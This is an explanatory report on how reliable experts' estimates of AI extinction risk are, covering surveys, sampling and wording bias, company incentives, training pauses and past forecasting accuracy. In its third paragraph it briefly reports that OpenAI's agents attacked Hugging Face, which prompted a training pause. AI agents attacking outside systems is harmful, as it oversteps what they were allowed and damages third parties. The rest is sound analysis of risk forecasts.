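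Other insiders gave higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who gave no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams might not be much more pessimistic than Hubinger. If he thought regulation or a slowdown was 85% likely, and that either would remove the danger, his overall estimate would be 15% of 70%, or about 10%.

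On 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators without waiting for other companies to do the same. Altman agreed that the pace should slow. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Irving thought this was too little. He thought the companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate, since any of them could simply stop. The companies have a point, because a company that stopped alone would leave its rivals' systems as dangerous as before, but each company can also use this argument as a convenient reason to carry on.

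In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In late September, it announced a much wider pause in training and testing its most capable models, until it was confident that it had better safeguards. A pause is stronger evidence of what a company believes than a letter, because it costs money and may help competitors. Still, OpenAI may have feared lawsuits and regulators as well as its own models, and by November it had a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The pauses also concerned immediate dangers, and a company can stop for a few weeks to repair a test environment and still believe that AI will do far more good than harm.

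Others reject a general slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested in September that the industry didn't need one, though he added that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

Researchers are divided too. In the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked them what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. By October 2026, nearly 40% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll wanted to slow the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) apparently describes the same poll and reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. The incidents of that summer may have changed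 minds, but the two surveys asked different people different questions.

### Who answers, and what they are asked

About 90% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually worried. In the forum discussion *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered how much this could matter. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers think the chance of extinction is at least 10%, and 30% of them reply, compared with 10% of the others. The survey would get 60 worried answers and 80 calmer ones, so 43% of respondents would be worried, compared with 20% of all the researchers.

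In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that this kind of bias did not produce the headline result. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that campaigners did not create the figure by answering the survey in large numbers, but weaker evidence about the people who never replied.

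Selection can have a large effect on survey answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question beforehand, the median answer was around 50%. People who are relaxed about AI seldom attend such events.

The AI Impacts sample probably also includes too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues it draws on. That could matter because Field, Douglas and Krueger, who interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), found that the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier laboratories. Either group could be right, since company researchers see unreleased models but also work among people who expect a great deal from those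 models.

The wording of a question can change the answer even more than the choice of respondents. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Since wording can shift a forecast by 56 years, readers should not treat the difference between a 5% and a 10% chance of extinction as exact.

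The word "catastrophe" can also cover very different events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030. Catastrophe could mean either more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, and Hurricane Katrina exceeded the financial threshold. By contrast, Portfolio mentions a survey in which over 4,000 AI researchers named their main concern in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk. A person can think that disaster has a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening.

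### Who profits from a prediction

AI companies can profit from optimism, which attracts customers and investors. They can also profit from alarm, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful, and strict rules could be harder for small rivals to afford. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told interviewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her, according to SMARTmania.

Coxon denied that the warnings were marketing. In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he said that senior people tone down their fears in public. His resignation makes it hard to accuse him of promoting Anthropic, and NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. That is a good reason to think he is sincere, but it doesn't show that the warnings are correct.

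One way to check AI experts' estimates is to compare them with those of people who have less to gain. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. AI experts gave 3%, about eight times as much. The superforecasters know more about forecasting but less about AI, and neither group has been able to improve its extinction forecasts by learning from past mistakes.

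### How past forecasts turned out

Forecasts of AI's abilities are easier to check. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best result was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

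All three groups expected slower progress than the recent trend. With one doubling every 4.2 months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimates, 1.5 hours in April would become about six hours by the end of December and eight hours early in 2027. The median superforecaster expected eight hours in 2028, and the median expert in 2030. The trend could stop, but the institute concluded in another 2026 report that recent test results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

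Company leaders have made the opposite mistake. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and few people think that happened.

Forecasters in an online survey about 2025 did better. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their combined predictions were about right on tests of AI, too low on companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* adds that half of the forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

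Their success adds much more credibility to their views on the speed of progress than to their views on disaster, because a person can correctly predict next year's test scores without knowing how governments, companies or AI systems will behave. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record on human-level AI itself, let alone on whether its long-run effects will be good. Grace accepts in the AI Impacts FAQ that such forecasts are only rough estimates, but she thinks they are still worth collecting because many people had assumed that nobody who works on AI was worried about it, and the surveys proved them wrong.
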